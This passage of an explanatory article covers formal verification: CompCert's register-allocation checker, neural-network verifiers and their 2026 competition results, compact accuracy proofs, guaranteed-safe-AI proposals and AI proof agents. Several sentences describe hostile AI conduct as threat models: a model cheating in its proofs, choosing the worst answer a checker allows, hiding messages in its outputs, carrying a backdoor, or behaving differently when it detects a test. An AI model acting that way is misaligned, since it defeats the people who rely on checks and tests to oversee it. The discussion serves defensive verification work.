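One pass, register allocation, decides where to keep a program's variables. Before this pass, the program can use any number of variables, but a processor has at most a few dozen registers. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at once. Variables that don't fit go on the stack, which is slower to access.

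This amounts to coloring a graph. Each variable is a point, a line joins any two variables that can't share a register, and each register is a color. Nobody knows an algorithm that quickly finds the best coloring for every graph, so practical compilers use complicated rules of thumb. These are hard to verify, but it is easy to check that no line in the resulting coloring joins two points of the same color.

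CompCert originally checked only the coloring. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, describe a checker for the whole pass, and CompCert now uses a version of it. The unverified allocator receives a function and returns a new version with registers and stack positions in place of variables. Here is a small example, in which a arrives in register R1, b arrives in R2 and the result has to end up in R1:

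```
before allocation      after allocation
x := a + b             R2 := R1 + R2
y := a × 2             R1 := R1 × 2
z := x + y             R1 := R2 + R1
return z               return R1
```

The checker first confirms that the two versions perform the same operations in the same order. The allocator may insert instructions that only move values around, and may delete ones whose results the program never uses. The checker then works backward from the end, recording which variable has to equal which register at each point:

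```
before "return z":      z = R1
before "z := x + y":    x = R2 and y = R1
before "y := a × 2":    x = R2 and a = R1
before "x := a + b":    a = R1 and b = R2
```

At each instruction, the checker removes the equation that the instruction makes true and adds equations for the values the instruction reads. The equations left at the top match the places where a and b arrive, so the checker accepts.

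Suppose the allocator had put x in R1 and y in R2 instead. Both x = R1 and a = R1 would then have to hold after the first instruction. But that instruction overwrites R1 with x, and the program uses a later, so the checker would reject the allocation. For code with loops, the checker repeats the backward pass until the equations stop changing.

The developers prove one theorem about the checker:

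```
for every function f and every function f′:
  if check f f′ = true, then f′ behaves as f does
```

The allocator doesn't appear in this theorem, so nobody has to prove anything about how it works. The proof is another simulation, and its main invariant is that the equations for each point in the program hold whenever execution reaches that point. Rideau and Leroy's outline of the proof has only seven lemmas, including one that the equations still hold after both versions assign the same value at the same time. The equations differ for every program, but the checker computes them, so no person has to find them.

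If the check fails, CompCert reports an invalid register allocation and produces no code, as the source of *Module Allocation* shows. If the check of an optional optimisation failed, a compiler could keep the original code and continue. CompCert can't do that here, because the original code assumes an unlimited supply of variables and the processor has a limited number of registers.

### What the checker saves and what it costs

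The checker has 350 lines of code and 900 lines of proof. The earlier version, which checked only the coloring, needed 4,300 lines of proof to cover register allocation and moving values to and from the stack. Another team verified the coloring algorithm itself, and Rideau and Leroy put the total for that approach at more than 10,000 lines of proof, more than ten times as much as the checker needs.

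The compiler has to run the checker every time, which added 20% to the time for register allocation and 6% to total compilation time. The checker doesn't guarantee that compilation will succeed, whereas the longer proof guarantees that the coloring algorithm always finds a valid coloring. Rideau and Leroy had no false alarms on CompCert's test programs, but they didn't prove that there are none, and found it difficult even to state such a claim formally. No checker can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, because program equivalence is undecidable.

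The checker found several mistakes in one of its developers' own methods for using the stack. It also makes new allocators much easier to try. An intern at Gallium, a research group at the French institute Inria, replaced the allocator with one that used integer programming. The intern had to update the checker for changes elsewhere in CompCert, but didn't have to verify the new algorithm. Verifying it would have been of little use, because it took about five minutes to compile programs that the old one handled in two seconds, and the resulting code was often no faster.

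Other developers have used the method to reorder instructions so that they run faster. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a version that needs no proof for the part that chooses the order, only for the separate checker that confirms the old and new orders are equivalent. The method helps less with simple translations, where a checker might be as complicated as the code it checks. Leroy's team verified most of those directly.

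### What CompCert's users still have to trust

The trusted base excludes the allocator but still includes much else. The proof does not cover C preprocessing, assembly or linking, and it assumes that the formal definitions of C and the assembly language are correct. Rocq must also be sound, and both the tool that translates the compiler from Rocq into OCaml and the OCaml compiler that makes it executable must work correctly.

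CompCert has had bugs, some of which silently produced wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes one in which a program had two arrays with the same name, one of length 3 and one of length 4, and CompCert used the wrong array's length. The mistake was in the stage that works out what each name refers to, which runs before the verified part.

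The trusted base has shrunk since 2009. CompCert now has a parser proved to follow the grammar of C, though some surrounding steps remain unverified. For some PowerPC toolchains, AbsInt has also built Valex, a tool that compares the executable with the assembly code.

Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé aren't very worried. They think a developer is very unlikely to exploit one by accident and produce a compiler that passes its tests but is subtly wrong. This argument assumes the developers are honest, so it is weaker for proofs by an AI that might be trying to cheat.

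They also describe a subtler problem with calling unverified code. Rocq treats the allocator as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. If the code behind such a function is a counter that goes up by one at each call, Rocq can prove that two calls return the same number, but the numbers will differ when the program runs. This is unlikely to affect CompCert, which has no reason to call the allocator twice on the same input and rely on the results being equal.

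### Which AI outputs a checker can cover

The checker's theorem holds for every f′, so a language model could do the register allocation with the same guarantee. The guarantee would hold even if the model were unreliable or hostile, provided it could only return an answer and not interfere with the checker. Since models often give different answers to the same prompt, the proof should treat each answer as arbitrary. A variant of CompCert already does this for some of its unverified code, which makes the proofs longer. Because answers vary, the user can also ask again when the check fails.

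The method suits tasks where the answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a number or making a timetable that satisfies fixed rules. Sometimes checking is easy only if the answer comes with a certificate. In Rideau and Leroy's original design, for example, the allocator also returned a map matching instructions in the new code to those in the old, so the checker didn't have to work out the matches itself.

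The most general certificate is a formal proof. Leroy describes compilers that attach one to each program they produce, so that the user needs to trust only a proof checker. AI agents that submit proofs in Lean work in much the same way, but they have to find new lemmas for every answer. A specialised checker needs its lemmas proved only once, so it is better when the same kind of question comes up thousands of times.

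Some answers have no known short certificate. A coloring with ten colors is easy to check, but proving that nine would not be enough may require searching an enormous number of cases. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples was long because it had to rule out every way of dividing up a set of numbers.

A checker also enforces only the properties stated in its theorem. An allocator that put nearly everything on the stack could pass the check and still produce very slow code. A hostile model could choose the worst answer the checker allows, or use its choice among correct answers to send a hidden message.

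For many things people ask of AI, such as a fair summary or medical advice that suits the patient, nobody can prove a checker correct because nobody has formally defined a correct answer. A second model can grade the answer, but there is no way to prove that a high grade means the answer is right.

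## Proving claims about trained networks and their effects in the world

A verified checker covers one answer at a time. A proof about the trained network itself would cover every answer it can give, including its answers to inputs that nobody has tried. The claims about networks that people can state exactly mostly have this form:

```
for every input x in the region R:
  network(x) is in the set S
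```

If the claim is that an image classifier is robust, R contains the images close to one photograph, and S contains the scores that rank the right class first. For a network that steers a drone, R might contain every situation with an obstacle less than ten metres ahead, and S might contain every command to turn.

### Verifying two units by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs 0. This network has one input and two units:

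```
f₁ = ReLU(x)
f₂ = ReLU(−x)
y  = f₁ + f₂
```

Suppose the claim is that y is less than 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The quickest approach is to work out the range of each unit separately. Both f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it allows both units to output 1 at once. That can't happen, since f₁ is 1 only at x = 1 and f₂ is 1 only at x = −1.

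A case split solves the problem. A unit is active if its total is positive and inactive otherwise, and once we know which, its output is a simple linear function of its inputs:

1. If the first unit is active, x is positive. The second unit then outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
2. If the first unit is inactive, x is zero or negative. Then f₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The first case uses a small auxiliary lemma: the second unit outputs 0 whenever the first is active. Without it, the proof would also have to split into cases on whether the second unit is active.

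### Why the cases multiply

Each extra ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so n units can have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case from drone collision avoidance, have 300 ReLU units each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most of these probably never occur, but a verifier has to prove that.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, point out. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. One can see why by building logic puzzles out of ReLU units:

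```
for x between 0 and 1:
  x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0       exactly when x is 0 or 1

for a, b and c equal to 0 or 1:
  ReLU(1 − a − b − c) = 0    exactly when at least one of them is 1
```

If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the first formula forces an input to be one or the other, and the second expresses "a or b or c". Writing 1 − a in place of a expresses "not a". Together, these can turn any puzzle in Boolean logic into a network of reasonable size, and some input makes all the network's outputs 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

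NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical verifiers avoid most of the splits by using better bounds. The range calculation above failed because it forgot how the two units depend on x. Linear bound propagation remembers this by bounding each unit with straight lines. When x is between −1 and 1, the graph of f₁ never rises above the line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, and f₂ has a similar line in the other direction:

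```
f₁  ≤  (1 + x)/2
f₂  ≤  (1 − x)/2
y = f₁ + f₂  ≤  1
```

The x cancels out, and the claim follows without any case split.

These lines are only approximate. At x = 0, the first one allows f₁ to be as high as ½, although its true value is 0. In a deep network, such errors pass from each layer to the next, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases, or cuts the input region in two. The lines fit more closely in each half, so the verifier recomputes the bounds there, drops any half where the new bounds prove the claim, and splits the others again.

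### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The tool that won the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, works in this way. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bounds it can, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. The main track had 3,373 problems, or instances. These are the results that Ladner and colleagues report for five of the 13 tools, with approximate percentages:

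| Tool | Solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without branching. It found most of the counterexamples the winner did, but proved only about a quarter as many properties. Part of the gap may come from its slower hardware, as it had no graphics processor. Vibecheck came second, although Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote it in two months.

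The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (the numbers set during training). The largest, an image classifier with only 18 instances, had 138 million, and most of the others had fewer than 10 million. Large language models have billions. Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. One benchmark had networks with up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs, which leaves a much smaller region to search than an image with thousands of pixels.

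The competition is growing. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and in 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks.

The 94% success rate can't be assumed for typical networks, because researchers propose the benchmarks, the participants vote on which ones to include, and many of the instances cover very small regions. One group of proposers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5% of the questions timed out overall, and 14% did for the hardest network. The developers had trained these networks with methods designed to make robustness provable, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably do worse.

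### Verifiers that record their lemmas

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but when the verifier reports that none exists, users have to trust a large and heavily optimised program. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Verifying such a tool would be a huge job, so some researchers have instead modified verifiers to produce a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check.

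The certificate is a tree with the same case splits as the search. At the end of each branch is a list of multipliers that expose a contradiction. Take the first case of the two-unit example, and suppose that some input does give y ≥ 1.5. The network's equations in this case include:

```
y − f₁ − f₂ = 0
f₁ − x = 0
```

Multiplying both equations by 1 and adding them gives y − x − f₂ = 0. But y is at least 1.5, x is at most 1 and f₂ is 0, so the left side is at least 0.5, which is a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another. The proof checker only has to multiply and add to check them.

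The earlier lemma showed that f₂ is 0, so the certificate has to include a proof of that lemma too. A verifier derives many such lemmas, because a tighter bound on one unit may avoid a split later. It's unclear in advance which lemmas will be needed, so a simple proof-producing verifier stores them all.

Isac and colleagues developed two ways to remove surplus lemmas. The first traces back from each contradiction to find the lemmas it uses, then the lemmas those use, and deletes the rest. The second removes lemmas that tighten a bound more than the contradiction requires. Suppose the original bound on x in the example had been 1.2, and a lemma had tightened it to 1. With the original bound, the left side would still be at least 0.3, so the proof would work without the lemma.

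They tested these methods on a version of the verifier Marabou. The table shows averages over the questions that every version solved, with both methods switched on. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers:

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Reduction | Checking time | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 82% | 66 s → 8 s | +11% |
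| Control-system certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 69% | 14 s → 3 s | +7% |
| Image classification | 49,202 | 8,820 | 82% | 1,633 s → 266 s | +24% |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,853 | 37% | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | −2% |

For ACAS Xu, deleting the unused lemmas shortened the proofs by 80% and raised the number of questions the verifier solved from 123 to 151 out of 180. Before the deletion, the verifier ran out of memory on 57 questions. Afterwards it never ran out of memory, though it ran out of time on 29.

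In proofs about trained networks, a program finds the lemmas with almost no effort, whereas people had to find and prove every lemma in seL4. The difficulty is storing and checking the lemmas. Isac and colleagues tested their proof-producing verifier on every competition benchmark it could reasonably handle, and the largest of these networks had only 1,750 ReLU units. Their method also doesn't yet cover bound propagation, which the best tools rely on. The competition's organisers call requiring proofs a longer-term goal.

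### Proving how well a network performs on average

Proving that a network is robust around one photograph gives no information about how often it is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all of its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

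They chose a task simple enough to check exhaustively. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, which gives 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models, but these had only one layer and left out many of the usual parts. The 151 networks had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

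Each proof strategy consists of a program that calculates a bound from a network's weights, together with a proof that the bound is always valid:

```
for every network M of this design:
  bound(M)  ≤  accuracy of M
```

As with CompCert's checker, people have to prove the theorem only once, and can then run the program on any number of networks. Gross and colleagues created 102 strategies. Since running the program takes up nearly all of the complete proof, they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. These are three of the strategies:

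| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate parts | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| A fuller explanation of how the parts work | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points.

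### The explanation as a lemma

The shorter proofs are possible because Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking a weighted average, and the weights are called attention. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 30 gets more than half of the total weight even next to three 29s. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

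The second proof uses a lemma about averages. In the input 5, 9, 30, 12, the largest number is 30 and the last is 12, so the other two are distractions. Simpler inputs, such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12, have only one distracting value. Roughly speaking, because attention takes an average, a mixture of 5 and 9 is no more likely to cause an error than the worse of the two alone. So if the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from these numbers, with the same largest and last number, it is right on the original.

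The proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, even for longer inputs. With brute force, each extra position in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

The shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the input, so a proof can treat all sufficiently small distractions as one group and assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues also estimated how many values each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't account for them. The estimates were 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the second proof and 2¹³ for the third. This supports their conclusion that shorter proofs require more understanding of the network, though all the evidence comes from one simple task.

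The explanation plays the same role as an invariant in a proof about software. It doesn't appear in the claim about accuracy, and somebody has to find it. Unlike an invariant, which has to be exactly true, an explanation of a network is usually only approximate, so the proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out.

### Why small errors add up

A proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 terms, each of which could be off by 1 in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 10. Without information about how the errors are related, a proof has to allow for an error of 100. Errors can grow much faster when steps multiply. If each step could be 10% too high, the result could be 46% too high after four steps and about 117 times the correct value after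 50.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in networks with a single layer. These networks calculate attention by multiplying several matrices together. The product has one dominant pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with this pattern alone causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

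Better lemmas can recover some of the loss. Two parts of a calculation often depend on the same input, and taking the worst case of each part separately can assume two different values for that input at once, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues moved most of the shared dependence into one of the parts, which raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70% with about the same number of operations. In another proof strategy, replacing a standard method of bounding the error with a better one raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.0003% to 63%.

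They suspect that errors often fail to build up in a network for no reason that can be explained briefly. If that is right, short worst-case proofs about deep networks may not exist, even for networks that work well. They suggest, as one alternative, estimating the typical effect of the errors, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

Later researchers have used the method partly to test explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends turning a proposed explanation into a proof, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound. This test is useful even when nobody needs the proof's guarantee.

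Accuracy over all inputs also has to be defined. For the four-number task, every input was equally likely and the right answer was obvious. Defining it for a chatbot would require a probability for every possible conversation and a formal way to score the replies.

### Claims about harm

The claim that people care about most is that a system won't cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, argues that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees of this, as the developers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. In simplified form, such a guarantee might be:

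```
for every situation s that the world model allows:
  probability of harm, starting from s  ≤  p
```

The world model describes the system's surroundings, and the safety specification defines harm and sets the acceptable limit p. The definition allows the verifier's evidence to be a proof or a weaker guarantee, such as a risk estimate that approaches a true upper bound with more computing time.

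The arguments for this approach are mainly about the limits of testing. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can also hide a backdoor in a network that is practically impossible to find without the trigger. Above all, tests support conclusions about later use only if later use resembles the tests. That assumption fails if a system can detect a test and behaves differently during it, and it becomes less reliable as AI changes the world around it.

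Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% with better theory. The comparison supports the use of theory, but engineers achieved the lower rate without a proof covering everything that could happen to a bridge.

The obvious objection is that the proof would be about the world model, and nobody has a good enough one for most of the harms people worry about. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything dangerous would require predicting how any new sequence would affect a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a critic of the approach, says a model that could predict effects on the whole body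 would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body in question.

Many harms lack a specification too. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a definition of misinformation can't depend only on whether a statement is true. The difficulty arises even when everything involved is software. Proving that an AI agent never sends a message that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server would require a specification that covers all the servers on the internet, including their unknown bugs.

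### Replies to the objections

Supporters reply that the world model can be an overestimate, allowing everything that could really happen and perhaps more, so it doesn't have to be complete or exact. For example, a proof that a car stops in time doesn't require knowing how slippery the road is if it holds for every value from dry asphalt to ice. This is a good reply when the unknown is a single number within known limits, but with many unknowns it leads to the same problem as the compact proofs. If the model allows every combination of worst cases, it may be possible to prove safety only for a system that does nothing.

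Another reply is that developers can design systems to be easy to verify, and can choose narrower claims. They might prove that a synthesiser will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. Guarantees like this seem much more realistic, and some supporters had them in mind from the start. The synthesiser guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

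One can also replace the network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter, describes a system that works out what algorithm a network has learned and rewrites it as an ordinary Python program. In a toy example, the researchers proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. The proof applies to the program, so it only helps a user who runs the program instead of the network. It isn't clear how far this approach can go, because no one knows whether a short program could do most of what a language model does.

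Formal guarantees about physical behavior work best when the physics is simple. Suppose a network balances a pole, and the world model consists of the pole's equations of motion. A second network, V, gives each state of the pole a score that is never negative, and a verifier proves this:

```
for every state s with V(s) between 1 and 10:
  V(next state after s)  ≤  V(s) − 0.01
```

If the pole starts with a score of 10 or less, the score must fall below 1 within about 900 steps, so if only nearly upright states score below 1, the pole ends up nearly upright. The compiler proof uses a similar argument about a falling whole number. V is called a neural certificate. Training can find one that a person couldn't write down, and nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier checks the result. The 2026 competition included two benchmarks for verifying control systems like this one, but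 their networks had at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as running a power grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a world model and a specification.

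ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled the phase for developing specialised AI for the workflow because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA also cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had been mistaken.

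Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. Neural certificates are still part of the plan, but the first applications are in cybersecurity.

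These changes don't settle the argument about world models, since ARIA's stated reasons for them were the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement. But the programme has moved toward claims that don't need a model of the whole world. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

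## How AI agents find lemmas and complete proofs

A proof agent is a language model that writes a proof, reads the proof assistant's output and corrects the proof until the proof assistant accepts it. By 2026, such agents could prove every lemma people gave them from some very demanding libraries. Finding the lemmas was a large part of the work on seL4, and there is much less evidence about whether agents can do that themselves.

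### One run of a proof agent

Tools such as Frama-C break a claim about a C program into many smaller claims, called proof obligations, which together imply it. Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, follow an agent of that name as it proves one of them in Rocq. The program works through an array. Its loop invariant is that every element it has already passed is a valid 32-bit integer, which means one between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. The agent has to show that the invariant still holds after another round. In simplified form:

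```
known:     for every k < i, element k is between the two limits
known:     element i is a valid 32-bit integer
known:     j ≤ i
to prove:  element j is between the two limits
```

The agent starts with the obvious step and applies the first fact to j. This requires a proof that j < i, but the agent has only j ≤ i, so it adds a small lemma that either j < i or j = i. If j < i, the original step now works. If j = i, the second fact should finish the proof, but Rocq can't match it to the goal, because the fact uses the defined term "valid 32-bit integer" and the goal spells out the two limits. The agent looks up the definition and substitutes it for the term, and an arithmetic command then completes the proof.

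An older agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases and looked up the same definition. But it never substituted the definition, and it used up its budget rewriting the address of the array element. AutoRocq had also tried ProofCoder's key steps in more than half of the tasks that only ProofCoder solved.

Afonso and colleagues used the same model, GPT-6 Sol, to run both agents on 200 of the most complex obligations from a collection based on small C programs. ProofCoder proved 120 and AutoRocq 94. When ProofCoder had to start again after every error instead of repairing the faulty part, it proved only 81. On 80 obligations from Linux kernel code, ProofCoder proved 48, AutoRocq 38, and the restarting version of ProofCoder 24. Nobody has proofs of all these obligations and some may be false, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%.

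### Two theorems from a cryptography project

The run above needed only one small lemma. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe two proofs in which an agent had to invent more general lemmas. Their company, Runtime Verification, translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and stated theorems about it. The agent, Logical Intelligence's Aleph, splits a goal into subproblems, tries to prove each one, and revises its plan based on which attempts succeed.

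The code comes from a toolkit for proving that a computer ran a program correctly, so that nobody has to run it again. This involves folding a large polynomial into a smaller one, round after round. One function decides how far to fold in the next round:

```
distance  :=  current − final
limit     :=  distance                                    if no new input is due
              the smaller of distance and current − next  otherwise
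result    :=  the smaller of limit and cap
```

People had stated two theorems, that the result is never more than the cap and that it is never more than the distance, and left the proofs blank. Both are obvious from the code above. They are harder to prove in Lean because subtraction can fail there, as it would in Rust if the answer were negative. Each step therefore returns either a value or a failure, and the proof has to unwrap these results before it can use the numbers.

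For the first theorem, Aleph stated and proved two helper lemmas:

```
1.  If "do x, then f" returns r,
    then x returned some value a, and f(a) returned r.
2.  If "a when a < b, otherwise b" returns r, then r ≤ b.
```

Lemma 1 lets the proof remove the subtractions one at a time until only the last line of the function remains. Lemma 2 then gives the bound. For the other theorem, Aleph proved a mirror image of lemma 2, whose conclusion is r ≤ a. Aleph also used the assumption that the current size is larger than the final one, so that machine subtraction gives the same answer as ordinary subtraction. The formal version of this theorem covers only the case where no new input is due.

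These lemmas don't mention folding, so proofs about other translated code can use them too. Lemma 1 serves much the same purpose as the stack-machine proof's lemma about running two programs in sequence.

Four more theorems about the same function still had no proof when Klaus and colleagues published in May. Elsewhere in the project, people had to find the loop invariants, decide what to assume about outside code, and prove some algebraic identities. One of those identities concerns a function that takes f(x), f(−x) and a number β and computes:

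```
( f(x) + f(−x) + β × (f(x) − f(−x)) / x ) / 2
```

Separating the even and odd powers in f gives f(x) = E(x²) + x × O(x²). Then f(x) + f(−x) is 2E(x²), and f(x) − f(−x) is 2x × O(x²). The whole expression equals E(x²) + β × O(x²), the value of the folded polynomial at x².

This is school algebra on paper, but in Lean the left side is a sequence of 13 operations on machine integers, each of which might overflow, and the definition of the folded polynomial comes from a separate library. People had to choose the Mathlib lemmas that connect the two.

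Klaus and colleagues conclude that the agents made them more productive but that specifications, invariants and the choice of mathematical concepts remained human work. They base this on two theorems and some informal experiments, which are weak evidence about agents in general. This division of labor is still plausible, because Aleph's lemmas follow from the form of the code, while an invariant often has to state something that appears in neither the code nor the goal.

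### Coding agents and step-by-step search

Aria, the system presented in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), gives a whole lemma to the coding agent Claude Code and lets it choose its own approach. Most earlier provers told the language model how to proceed, for example by asking for one step at a time. After each attempt, a surrounding program runs Rocq and, if the proof fails, sends back the line that failed, the error message and the remaining goal. The program also stops any command that runs for more than five minutes, and rejects a proof if the agent has left a gap or removed the lemma. The agent can try again up to 30 times.

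The main test used Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. A lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days to prove. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, and Aria, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proved every one. It succeeded at the first attempt on 79% of them and never needed more than 28 retries. The average lemma took about five minutes and the slowest nearly five hours. Aria also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, where earlier systems based on language models had proved barely one in eight.

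Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs during training. Kan and colleagues doubt that it recalled them, because Aria's proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma has an obvious one-line proof. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas in three files from the Rocq version of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean. No Lean proofs of these lemmas existed for the model to memorise, although Rocq proofs did.

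Agents seem to do better with smaller lemmas. The Lean version divides the material into 72 lemmas and the Rocq version into 49. Aria proved 90% of the Lean lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Rocq ones. Kimi K2.6, an open model, could also prove short lemmas, but it often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines.

Another design uses a much smaller model and far more search. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to suggest the next step of an Isabelle proof. A step is usually a command together with the names of existing lemmas to use. The model suggests 128 steps at a time, and Isabelle tries them all. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real ones with similar names. The system then continues from the partial proofs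 the model rates most promising. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic proof finder, tries to complete the best of them.

Such a search produces many useless positions. For one theorem about overflow in machine addition, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to a position equivalent to one the system had already reached. More than half of the rest led to false goals, which Isabelle's tools detected by finding counterexamples. About a quarter of the steps were worth following up.

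Nobody has tested these designs on the same lemmas with the same model, so it isn't clear how much of Aria's success comes from its design and how much from Opus 4.7. The ProofCoder experiment is better evidence about the effect of design, because both of its agents used the same model. The agent with more freedom did better.

### Searching for lemmas deliberately

*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents LemmaNet, a system built on AutoRocq that treats finding lemmas as a separate task. Its design is based on the observation that proof obligations are often much more complicated than the facts they express.

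For example, one Linux function reads a string two characters at a time. The claim to prove is that the reading position never falls behind the start of the string, which is obvious because the position only moves forward. But the proof obligation that Frama-C generates also describes memory, pointers and integer limits, and is more than 20 lines long even after simplification.

LemmaNet first reads the C code and writes its own simple version of the claim, which it proves. That version has no authority, because the model might have misunderstood the program. LemmaNet uses it only as a guide for suggesting lemmas that could help with the official obligation. Here it found two:

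```
1.  If p and q are in the same block of memory, p ≤ q and k ≥ 0,
    then p ≤ q + k.
2.  If p ≤ q, then p and q are in the same block of memory.
```

The start of the string is no later than the current position, so by lemma 2 the two positions are in the same block. Lemma 1, with k = 2, then gives the claim for the next position. During the proof, LemmaNet can also adapt a lemma that doesn't quite fit or suggest a new one.

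Zhao and colleagues tested LemmaNet on 941 proof obligations from C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel and a parser for security certificates. Using GPT-5.2, LemmaNet proved 364, 27% more than the 287 AutoRocq proved with the same model. Without the stage that reads the program, LemmaNet proved 301.

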